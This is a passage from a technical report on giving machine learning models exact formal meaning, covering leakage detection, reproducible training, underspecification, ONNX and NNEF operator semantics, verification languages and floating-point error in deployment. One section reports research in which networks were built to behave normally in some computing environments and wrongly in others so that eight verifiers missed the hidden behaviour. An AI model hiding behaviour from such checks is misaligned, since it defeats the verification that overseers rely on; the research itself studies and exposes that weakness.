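They then ran an implementation on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, after excluding 302 that the software couldn't read. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real leaks, a precision of 93 percent. In one notebook, the author had misunderstood how Python counts the end of a range and put the same row in both the training and the test data. The two false alarms arose because two library functions share a name and only one of them mixes rows. More than 99 percent of the analyses took less than a second, fast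 enough to run while someone types.

The precision figure covers only the alarms, and Urban and colleagues don't report how many leaks the software missed. The implementation is also less trustworthy than the theorem because it handles only part of Python. For example, it doesn't account for two names referring to the same table, although only 0.5 percent of the notebooks contained such assignments. The 25 leaks amount to about 1 percent of the notebooks, far below the shares in the medical reviews. This is weak evidence that leakage is rare, because the notebooks came from fairly experienced competitors and the analysis doesn't detect when people choose among models by their test scores.

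*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes an analysis that covers repeated use of the test data. The analysis translates Python code into logical facts and queries them. Roth gives its accuracy as 92.9 percent, and *LeakageDetector* (2025) packages it as a plugin for a code editor.

All these tools depend on a description of what each library function does to the rows of a table. Each tool's developers now write that description themselves, and an error in it can cause the tool to miss data leakage in a notebook. A formal semantics for the few libraries that most analysts use would serve every such tool, so public funding for it makes more sense than requiring each hospital and bank to provide one.

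### Training as a function and as a distribution

Once the data are ready, training turns them into a model. We can write it as a function:

```
M = Train(D, C, h, s, m)
```

D is the prepared data, and C is the training code. The hyperparameters h are settings the developer chooses, such as the number of passes through the data. The seed s is the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, and m is the machine, including its chips and software library versions. If all five are fixed in enough detail, training produces one particular model M.

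Most descriptions of training omit the seed and the machine. What they define is then a probability distribution over models. For any set A of models, such as those that obey the bank's debt rule, the probability of A is

```
P(A) = probability, over s and m, that Train(D, C, h, s, m) is in A
```

Both versions are mathematically exact, and a specification should make clear which one it means.

The machine belongs in the formula because the result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In Float32, the 32-bit format in which the toy loan score came out slightly wrong, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A graphics chip divides a long sum among many processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between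 runs. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before.

The effect of a seed also depends on the code. Roth's Python and R programs use the same seed, 42, for the same kind of model but generally return different models, because the underlying libraries generate random numbers differently and have different default settings. Both 42 and 43 are valid seeds under the grammar, which leaves reproducibility to other tools.

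Bitwise reproducibility means that a second run produces the same model down to the last bit. Developers have to fix every seed and force the libraries to combine numbers in a set order, which is often slower and isn't supported by some operations. They must also keep the same library versions, the same type of chip and an exact copy of the data, which is awkward if patients later have the right to have their records deleted. This takes little effort for a loan model that trains in a minute on one processor, but for a network that trains on thousands of chips, a set order can waste expensive computing time, and replacing a broken chip halfway through may change how the machines divide the work.

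An auditor who can repeat a training run can confirm that the bank trained its model as it says it did, but the repeated run also reproduces any mistake. In research, according to Princeton University's page, even a result caused by a bug would count as reproducible if the only test were running the same code on the same data. A bank that only needs to show which model it used can archive the model file instead of retraining the model.

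### What can be proved about training

Training usually works by gradient descent. The program computes a number called the loss, which measures how badly the current weights fit the data. It then computes the derivative of the loss, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Derivatives have an exact definition, so we can prove that a program computes them correctly, as George and colleagues did for TorchLean.

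We can also prove things about the steps. Take a model with a single weight w, the loss (w − 3)² and a step size η. The derivative is 2(w − 3), and one step gives

```
new w     = w − η × 2(w − 3)
new w − 3 = (1 − 2η) × (w − 3)
```

For any η between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − 2η lies between −1 and 1, so every step brings w closer to the best value, 3. Similar proofs show that logistic regression approaches its lowest possible loss if the steps are small enough. The loss of a neural network usually has many local minima, and the general theorems guarantee at most that training approaches a point where the slope of the loss is zero. They also assume exact arithmetic.

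A low loss on past loans is not yet a good prediction for new ones. Generalisation bounds address this gap, and the simplest useful one relies on the absence of leakage. Suppose a model gets a fraction e of n test cases wrong. If nothing fitted depends on the test rows, and those rows are independent draws from the same population as future cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
true error rate ≤ e + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
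```

With 10,000 test loans and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.012, so the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 1.2 percentage points. If an analyst picks the best of 100 models by their scores on the same loans, 1/δ becomes 100/δ and the margin widens to 1.9 points. A proof that the test rows didn't leak establishes one of the assumptions needed to guarantee these margins.

A bound based on the training data alone is much harder to obtain, because it must allow for every model that training might have returned. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000 versions. Replacing the 100 with that number gives a margin of 105 percentage points for 10,000 training loans, which is useless. With a million loans, the margin is still about 11 points. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but the held-out test is simpler and usually stronger for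 a bank or hospital that can set data aside.

Like the rule of three, this guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and it concerns only the average case.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that average scores can conceal differences between models. They call a workflow underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. A workflow can be underspecified even if a hospital has documented every training setting, because the data and the test don't determine which of these models is the right one.

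Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. Yet under the standard equations, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second. A program that fits the early cases will return one answer or the other depending on where its search begins.

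In each medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They confirmed that the ordinary test scores were nearly equal, then applied a stress test, which measures how a model performs on inputs chosen because they matter in practice.

One experiment used ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' AUCs varied more on 287 pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 pictures of the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). The experiment also compared calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. Two of the models had almost identical calibration for the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. A clinic with only the familiar cameras could not have told these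 two models apart.

The evidence from ten models for classifying skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether small samples could explain this, and accuracy varied more than expected on only one of the four skin types they examined (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, a result like that can easily occur by chance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

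Linear models can have the same problem as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a developer has to choose one to represent each cluster, and the choice hardly affects accuracy among the British participants whose data trained the models. Among participants classed as non-British, accuracy varied much more between models, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135). A simple loan model with several overlapping measures of income could behave the same way when the bank enters a new region.

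The experiment closest to the hospital's alarm concerns acute kidney injury and uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts the injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three internal designs. They wanted to know whether the network relied on physiology, such as a blood test result, or on hospital routine, such as the hour at which someone ordered the test. Routines differ between hospitals and change over time. They concluded that the workflow did not determine which of the two the network relied on, so two developers who followed the same description could obtain alarms that depend on different things.

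These experiments date from 2020, and most of the ensembles were small. Roth's companion study covers many more data sets but addresses a different question. Training with several seeds and reporting the best score inflated the result in 92 percent of cases, but the gain was mostly noise and vanished in data sets of 5,000 rows or more. This fits the earlier findings, because models trained with different seeds are nearly equal in quality on familiar data. A larger test of the same kind therefore won't show the differences that appear with a new camera.

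Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, extend the concern to data preparation. Scientists who study the brain through EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, can clean their data in many defensible ways. When Zhan and colleagues varied these choices and required stability across data sets, the survival rate was about 0.0004 percent. That figure partly reflects their strict criterion. They are also studying scientific claims about hidden mechanisms, and they say ordinary prediction depends less on such choices. Still, a hospital has to decide whether to fill in a missing blood test with the patient's last value or a typical one. An exact record of that decision, like the records bioinformaticians keep of their workflows, does not show whether the other option would have led to different alarms.

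D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each behaviour that the application requires, and building known requirements into training where possible. Their results suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The bank could, for example, restrict training to models that obey its debt rule, which would remove many unwanted candidates before any test. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that a stress test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. A lender would therefore still have to test each retrained model, even with a complete formal semantics for the training procedure.

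## Specifying what a trained model computes

After training, the bank has a file that lists operators, the connections between them and a fixed set of weights. This file is a program. Anyone with a definition of each operator could work out an applicant's score from it by hand, so the model can have an exact meaning however the bank trained it. The main obstacle is that tools define the same operator differently or leave out part of its definition.

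### From operators to a function

Real networks work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list of 30 measurements or an image with 28 rows and 28 columns. In TorchLean, George and colleagues give each operator a type that fixes the shapes of the arrays it accepts and returns. The meaning of a graph then takes two lines:

```
value of node i = ⟦operator i⟧(values of the nodes that feed node i)
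⟦G⟧(x)          = values of the output nodes when the input nodes hold x
```

This works because the graph has no cycles and each node gets its value only once, so a valid order of evaluation always exists and all valid orders give the same result.

TorchLean's types catch mistakes that ordinary libraries let through. Suppose a model gives each applicant three outputs and adds a separate correction to each output. If the program processes three applicants at once, it has a 3 × 3 array of outputs and a list of three corrections, which it can add along the rows or down the columns. Both produce a 3 × 3 array, but one wrongly applies the same correction to all three of an applicant's outputs. TorchLean makes the programmer state how to expand the list to match the array.

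The same two lines work over real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals. If the interval version of every operator encloses all the results the operator can produce, then the interval version of the whole graph encloses all the results the graph can produce. We can prove this one node at a time, in the order of evaluation. The enclosure may be loose, though. For example, a graph might compute 3 × d and 2 × d and subtract the second from the first. For d between 0.5 and 0.7, the true answer is d, but interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 1.0 and 1.4 from one between 1.5 and 2.1 and gets a range from 0.1 to 1.1. This range is too wide because intervals don't record that both numbers come from the same d. Affine bounds, which record how each value depends on the inputs, recover the exact range here.

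### Two kinds of padding

Many image networks contain max pooling, which shrinks an array by moving a small window across it and keeping the largest number at each position. When the window doesn't fit the array, the program pads the array with extra cells at the edges. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) defines max pooling as a padding function followed by a pooling function. The padding function adds a stated number of rows at the top and bottom and columns at the left and right, and fills them with a stated value. The pooling function applies a window of k × k cells in steps of s cells. For a padded array with n rows, the output has ⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1 rows, where the brackets mean rounding down.

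Gauffriau and colleagues compare the settings in two widely used training libraries, Keras and PyTorch. In Keras, the padding option "same" adds cells only on the right and at the bottom, and only as many as the window needs. In PyTorch, a padding of 1 adds one cell on every side. Here are both on a 3 × 3 array, with a 2 × 2 window that moves two cells at a time. A dot marks a padded cell, which holds the lowest number the format can represent and so never wins:

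```
input      Keras, "same"      PyTorch, padding 1

1 2 3      1 2 3 ·            · · · · ·
4 9 5      4 9 5 ·            · 1 2 3 ·
6 7 8      6 7 8 ·            · 4 9 5 ·
           · · · ·            · 6 7 8 ·
                              · · · · ·

output     9 5                1 3
           7 8                6 9
```

In Keras, the top left window holds 1, 2, 4 and 9, so it returns 9. In PyTorch, the top left window holds three padded cells and the 1. As a result, the 9 at the centre of the input ends up in opposite corners of the two outputs. Both outputs are 2 × 2, so the next layer accepts either and no error appears. A 4 × 4 input would be less dangerous, because PyTorch would return a 3 × 3 output and Keras a 2 × 2 output, and a later layer would probably reject the wrong shape.

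The result also depends on the value in the padded cells. If a corner window holds −3 and three padded cells, the rule above gives −3, but a program that pads with zeros gives 0.

Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that neither library's setting translates directly into the other's. The only valid conversion adds a separate padding step before the pooling. Their formula for the window also appears to contain a slip. They number the rows from 1, but the formula, read literally, starts the first window at row 2. A human reader corrects this without noticing, which is a good reason to have a proof assistant check such definitions.

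### What ONNX leaves open

Developers usually pass a trained model from one tool to another as an ONNX file. The ONNX project's *Intermediate Representation Specification* describes itself as the normative specification of the format's semantics, and it defines the graph fairly precisely. A model denotes a stateless function. The graph must have no cycles and must list its nodes in a valid order, and each node's output must have a unique name. Each file also lists the versions of the operator sets it uses.

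Even so, the specification lets programs interpret the same file differently. If a weight's name appears among both the stored constants and the inputs, a program may either allow or forbid the caller to replace the stored value. So the number 2 that multiplies an applicant's debts could be fixed in one bank's system and adjustable in another's.

The operators are a larger problem. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, ONNX records which number format each array uses but doesn't define what happens when a result falls outside that format's range. A signed 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, so it can't hold the result of 127 + 1. One program might return 127 and another −128, and neither would violate the ONNX specification.

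ONNX also has many operators, and they keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned components, reports 193 operators. Each file names the version it uses, so old files keep their meaning, but anyone who writes a formal semantics for ONNX has to choose a version and accept that it will not fully cover newer models.

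The ONNX project's *Security Assurance Case* warns that loading a model doesn't run the checker, and that a validated model may still contain nodes that break the specification. A hospital that receives an alarm model as an ONNX file therefore has to run the checker itself, and even then can't be sure that every node has a defined meaning.

This looseness helps most users, because each chip maker can implement an operator in whatever way runs fastest on its hardware. It is a problem when someone has to show that two programs compute the same thing.

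### NNEF and the order of execution

Gauffriau and colleagues, who had a draft aviation standard in mind, chose a different exchange format, NNEF, developed by the industry consortium Khronos. An NNEF model consists of a readable text file, with one instruction per line and all settings written out, and separate files for the weights. The Keras pooling above is written with padding (0, 1), (0, 1) and the PyTorch pooling with (1, 1), (1, 1), so readers don't need to know what "same" means. An inspector can also trace each piece of the deployed code back to a line in the model's text file.

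NNEF defines its operators almost completely but doesn't formally define how a list of instructions runs. Gauffriau and colleagues fill this gap with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each variable has a place, and a token there means its value is ready. An instruction can run when each of its inputs has a token. Running the instruction uses up those tokens and puts new ones on its result, one for each later instruction that needs the result.

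Here is the toy loan model, rearranged slightly:

```
a   = 2 × d
b   = m − 1
c   = a + b
out = max(0, c)
```

At the start, d and m have tokens, so the instructions for a and b can run in either order or at the same time on two processors. The instruction for c must wait for both. The text file lists a before b, but the Petri net shows that this order is optional. This matters to engineers who split a network between chips. Gauffriau and colleagues extend the format to describe such a split, and show that the separate nets, once synchronised, behave like the original.

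Their method covers only feed-forward networks, in which data never flows back to an earlier layer. NNEF also has few users, despite its better definitions. Two years later, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, which Pagetti also co-wrote, used ONNX because so many training libraries support it. A regulator who required NNEF would have to deal with its narrower support, so most current work tries to repair ONNX.

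### A safe version of ONNX

The ONNX working group on safety-related systems (SONNX), formed in 2024, is writing a profile, which is a restricted part of the format with complete definitions. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. In the talk *SONNX* (2026), Eric Jenn says the aim is to meet industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the standard. Developers could then keep their usual tools and give up only the operators or settings that the profile excludes. In 2026, Roy and colleagues noted that the group had not announced a release date.

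*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) presents part of the group's work. The specification of each operator begins with a document for human readers that defines the operator in prose, mathematics and examples, and lists the restrictions that ONNX and the profile place on its inputs. The formal version uses Why3, which turns a program and its specification into logical statements and passes them to automatic provers such as Alt-Ergo, Z3 and cvc5.

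Each operator has two descriptions in Why3, one abstract and one concrete. For addition, the abstract description defines the result at each position as the sum of the two inputs at that position. The concrete description is a loop over computer memory, where an array is stored as a single list. If a 2 × 3 array is stored row by row and we count from 0, the number in row i and column j is at position 3i + j. The proof shows that the loop computes the array that the abstract description defines. Why3 then translates the loop into C, which is used for much embedded software.

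The published operators include addition and sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The documentation also names convolution and matrix multiplication, and there is a formal specification of a complete logistic regression model. That example is useful because many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, which needs only a weighted sum and a sigmoid.

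A user still has to trust Why3, the provers, the translation into C and the C compiler. The project compiles the generated code with an ordinary compiler, but only to check its syntax. Some proofs also need steps chosen by hand, and replaying them requires the right versions of the tools.

*Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a Portuguese company in the group, describes a second paper that extends the method from single operators to whole graphs. The paper's abstract semantics allows any valid order of execution, much like the Petri net, while its concrete program follows one order and provably gets the right result. The company suggests using the verified code as an oracle, which testers would run beside a fast commercial implementation to compare the outputs. This may be the most practical use of the work, because the verified code doesn't have to be fast. The company's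 claim that verification and certification are impossible without formal semantics is too strong, since the FDA, for example, accepts tests and inspections as verification.

A student project at the University of Minho shows how much a proof can leave out. *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, applies Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C programs, to LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits. The tool generated 325 statements and proved them all, in less than a second each on average. The proofs establish that the program never reads or writes outside its memory, that its 27 intermediate arrays don't overlap, and that every shape fits the next layer.

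The whole-network proof relies on contracts, which specify what each operator's output must satisfy, rather than on the operators' code. The contract for matrix multiplication gives the full formula. The contract for convolution, which accounts for most of the computation in LeNet-5, doesn't yet cover the arithmetic, so a convolution that filled its output with zeros could pass. Sá and colleagues list this as future work, along with rounding, softmax and larger networks. A certificate with only "325 of 325 proved" on it would mislead a buyer who didn't know about these gaps.

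### Asking exact questions about a network

VNN-LIB 2.0 covers the questions that people put to verifiers. The bank's debt rule makes a good example because it compares two applicants, and version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input. Developers got round this by merging two copies of a network into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. In version 2.0, the bank can declare the second copy as equal to the first:

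```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [2])
  (declare-output S float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B float32 [2])
  (declare-output T float32 [1]))

(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (> S[0] T[0]))
```

The three assertions describe a violation of the rule: the two applicants have missed the same number of payments, and the second has at least as much debt but gets a lower risk score. Under the formal semantics, the query is satisfiable if some pair of inputs makes all three assertions true. If a verifier shows that no such pair exists, the model obeys the rule.

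The types also matter, because many verifiers assume real-number arithmetic. Roy and colleagues accommodate these tools by letting whoever writes a query put "real" in place of "float32". The verifier can then treat the arithmetic as exact, and anyone who reads the query can see that the answer may not hold for the deployed program.

The meaning of a query depends on what the network computes, which ONNX doesn't formally define. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of things that a model format must provide, including its number types, its comparison rules and a function ⟦·⟧ that gives each model a meaning. A future semantics for ONNX can serve as this theory, and a new version of ONNX then needs a new network theory but not a new VNN-LIB. The design is sensible, but it leaves the meaning of a query about an actual ONNX file incomplete for now.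 The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition for verifiers, planned to use the new language in 2026, and the teams behind several leading verifiers have agreed to support it.

### TorchLean

George and colleagues try to avoid the problem of exchange formats. In TorchLean, a developer defines a network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, in a PyTorch-like style. TorchLean then uses the same graph to run the network, compute its derivatives and prove bounds on its outputs. A developer can still import a model from PyTorch or ONNX, but the correctness of the import remains an explicit assumption.

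The central theorem states that backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives, returns the true derivative of ⟦G⟧ for any well-typed graph G, provided that each operator's own derivative rule is correct. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying by the derivative of each operator. When several later nodes use the same value, it adds up their contributions. In the toy loan model, with d = 0.6 and m = 1, the cutoff at 0 has no effect, so it contributes a factor of 1. Subtracting 1 and adding m also contribute 1, and doubling contributes 2. The derivative of the score with respect to d is therefore 2, so a small rise in the debt ratio raises the score by twice as much.

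The theorem holds over the real numbers, not over 32-bit floats. It also needs extra conditions at points such as 2 × d + m = 1, where the score starts to rise from 0 and has no derivative. The University of Edinburgh reports similar work in progress, called IsaGrad, in a different proof assistant.

George and colleagues tested the system on small problems. In one, a linear classifier correctly labelled 349 of 360 test images of digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For 318 of them, a checker written in Lean confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 in each pixel could alter the label. The checker took a fraction of a millisecond per image.

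A harder test involved 30 properties of networks that read handwritten digits. Plain interval arithmetic inside Lean proved none of them. CROWN, a method that uses affine bounds, proved six. A stronger version that ran outside Lean produced bounds that would establish 13, but those bounds count as proved only after Lean has checked them. Even the six proofs depend on an assumption, because the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's core can't reason about.

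TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. In a test with a small network that steers a physical system, one stage of the search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the Lean version, roughly 80,000 times as long. That is acceptable for an occasional audit of a small model but too slow for continuous loan pricing.

George and colleagues list what they have not proved. They have shown that the translation from program to graph preserves meaning for a simple class of programs, but not for every program a user can write. The proofs also do not cover the fast code for graphics chips or the link between the exact model of 32-bit arithmetic and the arithmetic of a real chip.

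### Which models have a semantics today

| Kind of model | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Formal specification in Why3, with verified operators | A released standard that includes it |
| Small feed-forward network | Graph semantics in TorchLean, with proved bounds for some operators | Proofs for the full range of operators and for fast code |
| Small image network such as LeNet-5 | NNEF description with a Petri net; proof of memory safety and shapes | Full proof of the convolution arithmetic in the C code |
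| Recurrent network | Specifications of some recurrent layers in TorchLean | Support in the NNEF method and in common code generators |
| Large language model | Definition of attention and small examples in TorchLean | A complete, agreed definition of a production system |

Recurrent networks feed some of their results back in at the next time step, so they suit data such as a patient's vital signs over several hours. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* reports that none of the code generators it considered could handle LSTM, a common recurrent operator, and that engineers had to rebuild the model by hand in another tool. The projects above concentrate on neural networks, and most of this work leaves out ensembles of decision trees, which many banks use. A tree should be easier to define than a network because it is only a series of comparisons.

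The work of defining a large language model grows with the number of different operators it uses, and even a network with billions of weights may repeat the same few dozen in every layer. Proving something about the model's behaviour is far harder, because a verifier has to account for the effect of all those weights. A rule that required only a definition could therefore apply to much larger models than a rule that required proofs.

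The characteristic operator of these models is attention, which lets each word draw on the others. George and colleagues define it as

```
Attn(Q, K, V, M) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d + M) V
```

Q, K and V are arrays computed from the text, and d is here the length of the vectors being compared, not the debt ratio. Softmax turns scores into nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The mask M adds minus infinity to the score of every word that the model should not use yet, which reduces its weight to 0. If three words have equal scores and the mask hides the third, the weights are ½, ½ and 0. Without the mask they are all ⅓, and the model can use the word it is supposed to predict. The code would still run and the results would look plausible. Because M is part of the formal definition, a graph with the wrong mask denotes a different function, and a proof can show the difference.

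In practice, companies compute attention with heavily optimised code such as FlashAttention, which processes the arrays in blocks to save memory. George and colleagues' theorems relate the mathematics of the block method to the definition, but they don't cover the code that runs on the chip. ONNX's support for these models is also still incomplete. LF AI & Data, which hosts the project, lists more operators for generative AI and better support for quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, as priorities for the next release. SONNX would then have to define any of these that it allows.

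Much of a language model's behaviour also comes from programs around the graph. One program cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. The graph takes those numbers and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Another program then picks one, often at random, and the cycle repeats. A hospital that used such a system to summarise patients' notes would need definitions of all these programs, and of the source of the random choices, before it could state exactly which summaries the system can produce.

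## Whether the deployed system computes what the specification says

Once the loan model's file has an exact meaning ⟦G⟧, a program on the bank's server still has to compute it, using that server's libraries, compiler and chip. Semantics preservation can be strict or loose. If run(x) is the score the program returns for applicant x, the two versions are

```
bit for bit:       run(x) = ⟦G⟧(x)           for every x
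within error ε:    |run(x) − ⟦G⟧(x)| ≤ ε     for every x
```

The strict version only makes sense if ⟦G⟧ is defined over machine numbers, because no program can return a real number that its number format can't represent.

If the deployed program's output matches the specified function's bit for bit, any test result or proof about the function also holds for the program, and even one differing bit is evidence of a fault.

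If the program agrees with the specification only to within an error ε, the assessor can conclude less about the program from the specification. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the bank refuses every score above 1.2. The program will accept an applicant whose specified score is below 1.199 and refuse one whose specified score is above 1.201. The assessor can't tell what it will do with applicants in between, but can count how many past applicants fell in that band. Properties proved of the specified model also become weaker when applied to the program. If the specified model obeys the debt rule, the assessor knows only that more debt never lowers the program's score by more than 0.002, since each of the two scores being compared may be off by 0.001.

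### Rounding and the order of a sum

Float32 keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, it can represent only multiples of 8, so the order of a sum matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

In the first line, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so the 1 is lost. If the hospital's alarm added these three numbers and paged a nurse whenever the total exceeded 0.5, one server would page the nurse and another would not, even with the same model and the same patient.

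Numbers that large would normally mean someone had scaled the inputs badly, but shorter formats can cause trouble with ordinary numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has no value between 1 and 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total then rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. With a limit of 1.004, only the first order would set off the alarm. In Float32, both orders give the same total.

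Programs add numbers in different orders because the fastest way to divide a sum among a chip's processors depends on the hardware and the size of the task. Some processors also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 0.99 rounds to 1.00, so subtracting 1 leaves 0. A fused step subtracts 1 from the exact product, 0.9999, and returns −0.0001.

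A specification can settle some of these choices and leave others open. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the specification fixes | What can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The formula over real numbers | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is out of range | The order of operations; approximations of functions such as eˣ |
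| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations | Fused steps; extra precision inside the processor |
| SL3 | Which hardware unit performs each operation, and how it rounds | Only a fault |

Bit-for-bit equality requires SL3. The ONNX format mostly provides SL0.

### Proofs about a different function

Most verifiers reason about the network at SL0. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this can make their guarantees false. They trained image classifiers and had a verifier certify that no small change to a given image could alter its label. They then found slightly changed images that the running program labelled differently. The network was nearly undecided on these images, so a rounding error could change the label. The library they used had several routines for the same operation, each with its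 own rounding errors, and they found such images for every routine they tried. They concluded that a verifier must model the program's arithmetic exactly or allow for its errors, and that ad hoc patches would not help.

Some verifiers allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that they allow for it in their own calculations, not in the deployed program's. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number result, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every result that the deployed program might return.

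A verifier that evaluates the sum above in the order (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gets exactly 1. This is correct over the real numbers, but a program that adds the 1 first returns 0. If the verifier had followed the program's order, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up, it would have gotten a range from 0 to 8, which contains both answers.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others, depending on the number format or the order of operations. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of the networks, so none was practically sound.

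Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead, so their results don't estimate how often an ordinary loan model would differ from its specification. The results matter most to a hospital that relies on a verifier's report when it buys a model from a supplier it has no particular reason to trust. Jia and Rinard also built a misleading network in one experiment, but their search for changed images is closer to ordinary use because they left the trained networks unaltered and chose only the inputs. However, they had trained those networks specifically to resist small changes to an image.

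Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they describe what one would need. If the program always uses the same known order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier that follows the same steps can give bounds that hold for the program. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which they suspect is computationally intractable in general. This is a good argument for specifying models at SL2 or above when someone intends to rely on a proof.

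### An error budget for helicopters

Valot and colleagues take the looser approach. They assume that developers have already tested the trained model against the truth and set a limit for each measure of error. Deployment can then add error up to the difference between that limit and the model's measured error.

One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error on the test data was 0.053, and the designers allowed 0.07. If deployment changes no prediction by more than the remaining 0.017, the mean error can't exceed the limit. They repeated the calculation for seven other measures. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains, which allowed a change of only 0.008. For a second model, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, the largest allowable change was 0.015.

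They then compared the trained models' predictions with those of several deployed versions:

| Arithmetic | Weight model: largest change (limit 0.008) | Load model: largest change (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
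| 14-bit integers | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The load model's two failures at an error of 0.01 are odd, because the limit was 0.015. Valot and colleagues give the errors to only one digit, so truncation may explain it. Either way, the main result is that with 32-bit numbers, the deployment error was thousands of times smaller than the limit.

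The embedded versions ran C code that code generators had produced from the model's description. Engineers can put this C code through the normal process for aircraft software. It was compiled without optimisation, which makes the program slower but easier to compare with its source.

The method is convenient because the people who deploy the model need only the error limit and a set of predictions to compare, not the helicopters' true weights. However, as Valot and colleagues acknowledge, the largest change among 4,288 test cases isn't necessarily the largest possible. They suggest that later work might prove the limit or bound the probability of exceeding it. Most of their measures are also averages, which suit a weight estimate better than a yes-or-no decision. A bank could preserve its model's average error and still reverse the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff, so it would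 also need to count such applicants.

### Chips and routines that outsiders can check

Integers avoid the problem of order, because adding them in any order gives the same total as long as it fits in the available bits. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes an open chip design that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. Each product is at most 16,384 in size, so the chip can add more than 130,000 of them before the total could overflow. But converting a model to 8-bit integers reduces its precision, which changes the function it computes, and both helicopter models had already failed at 12 bits.

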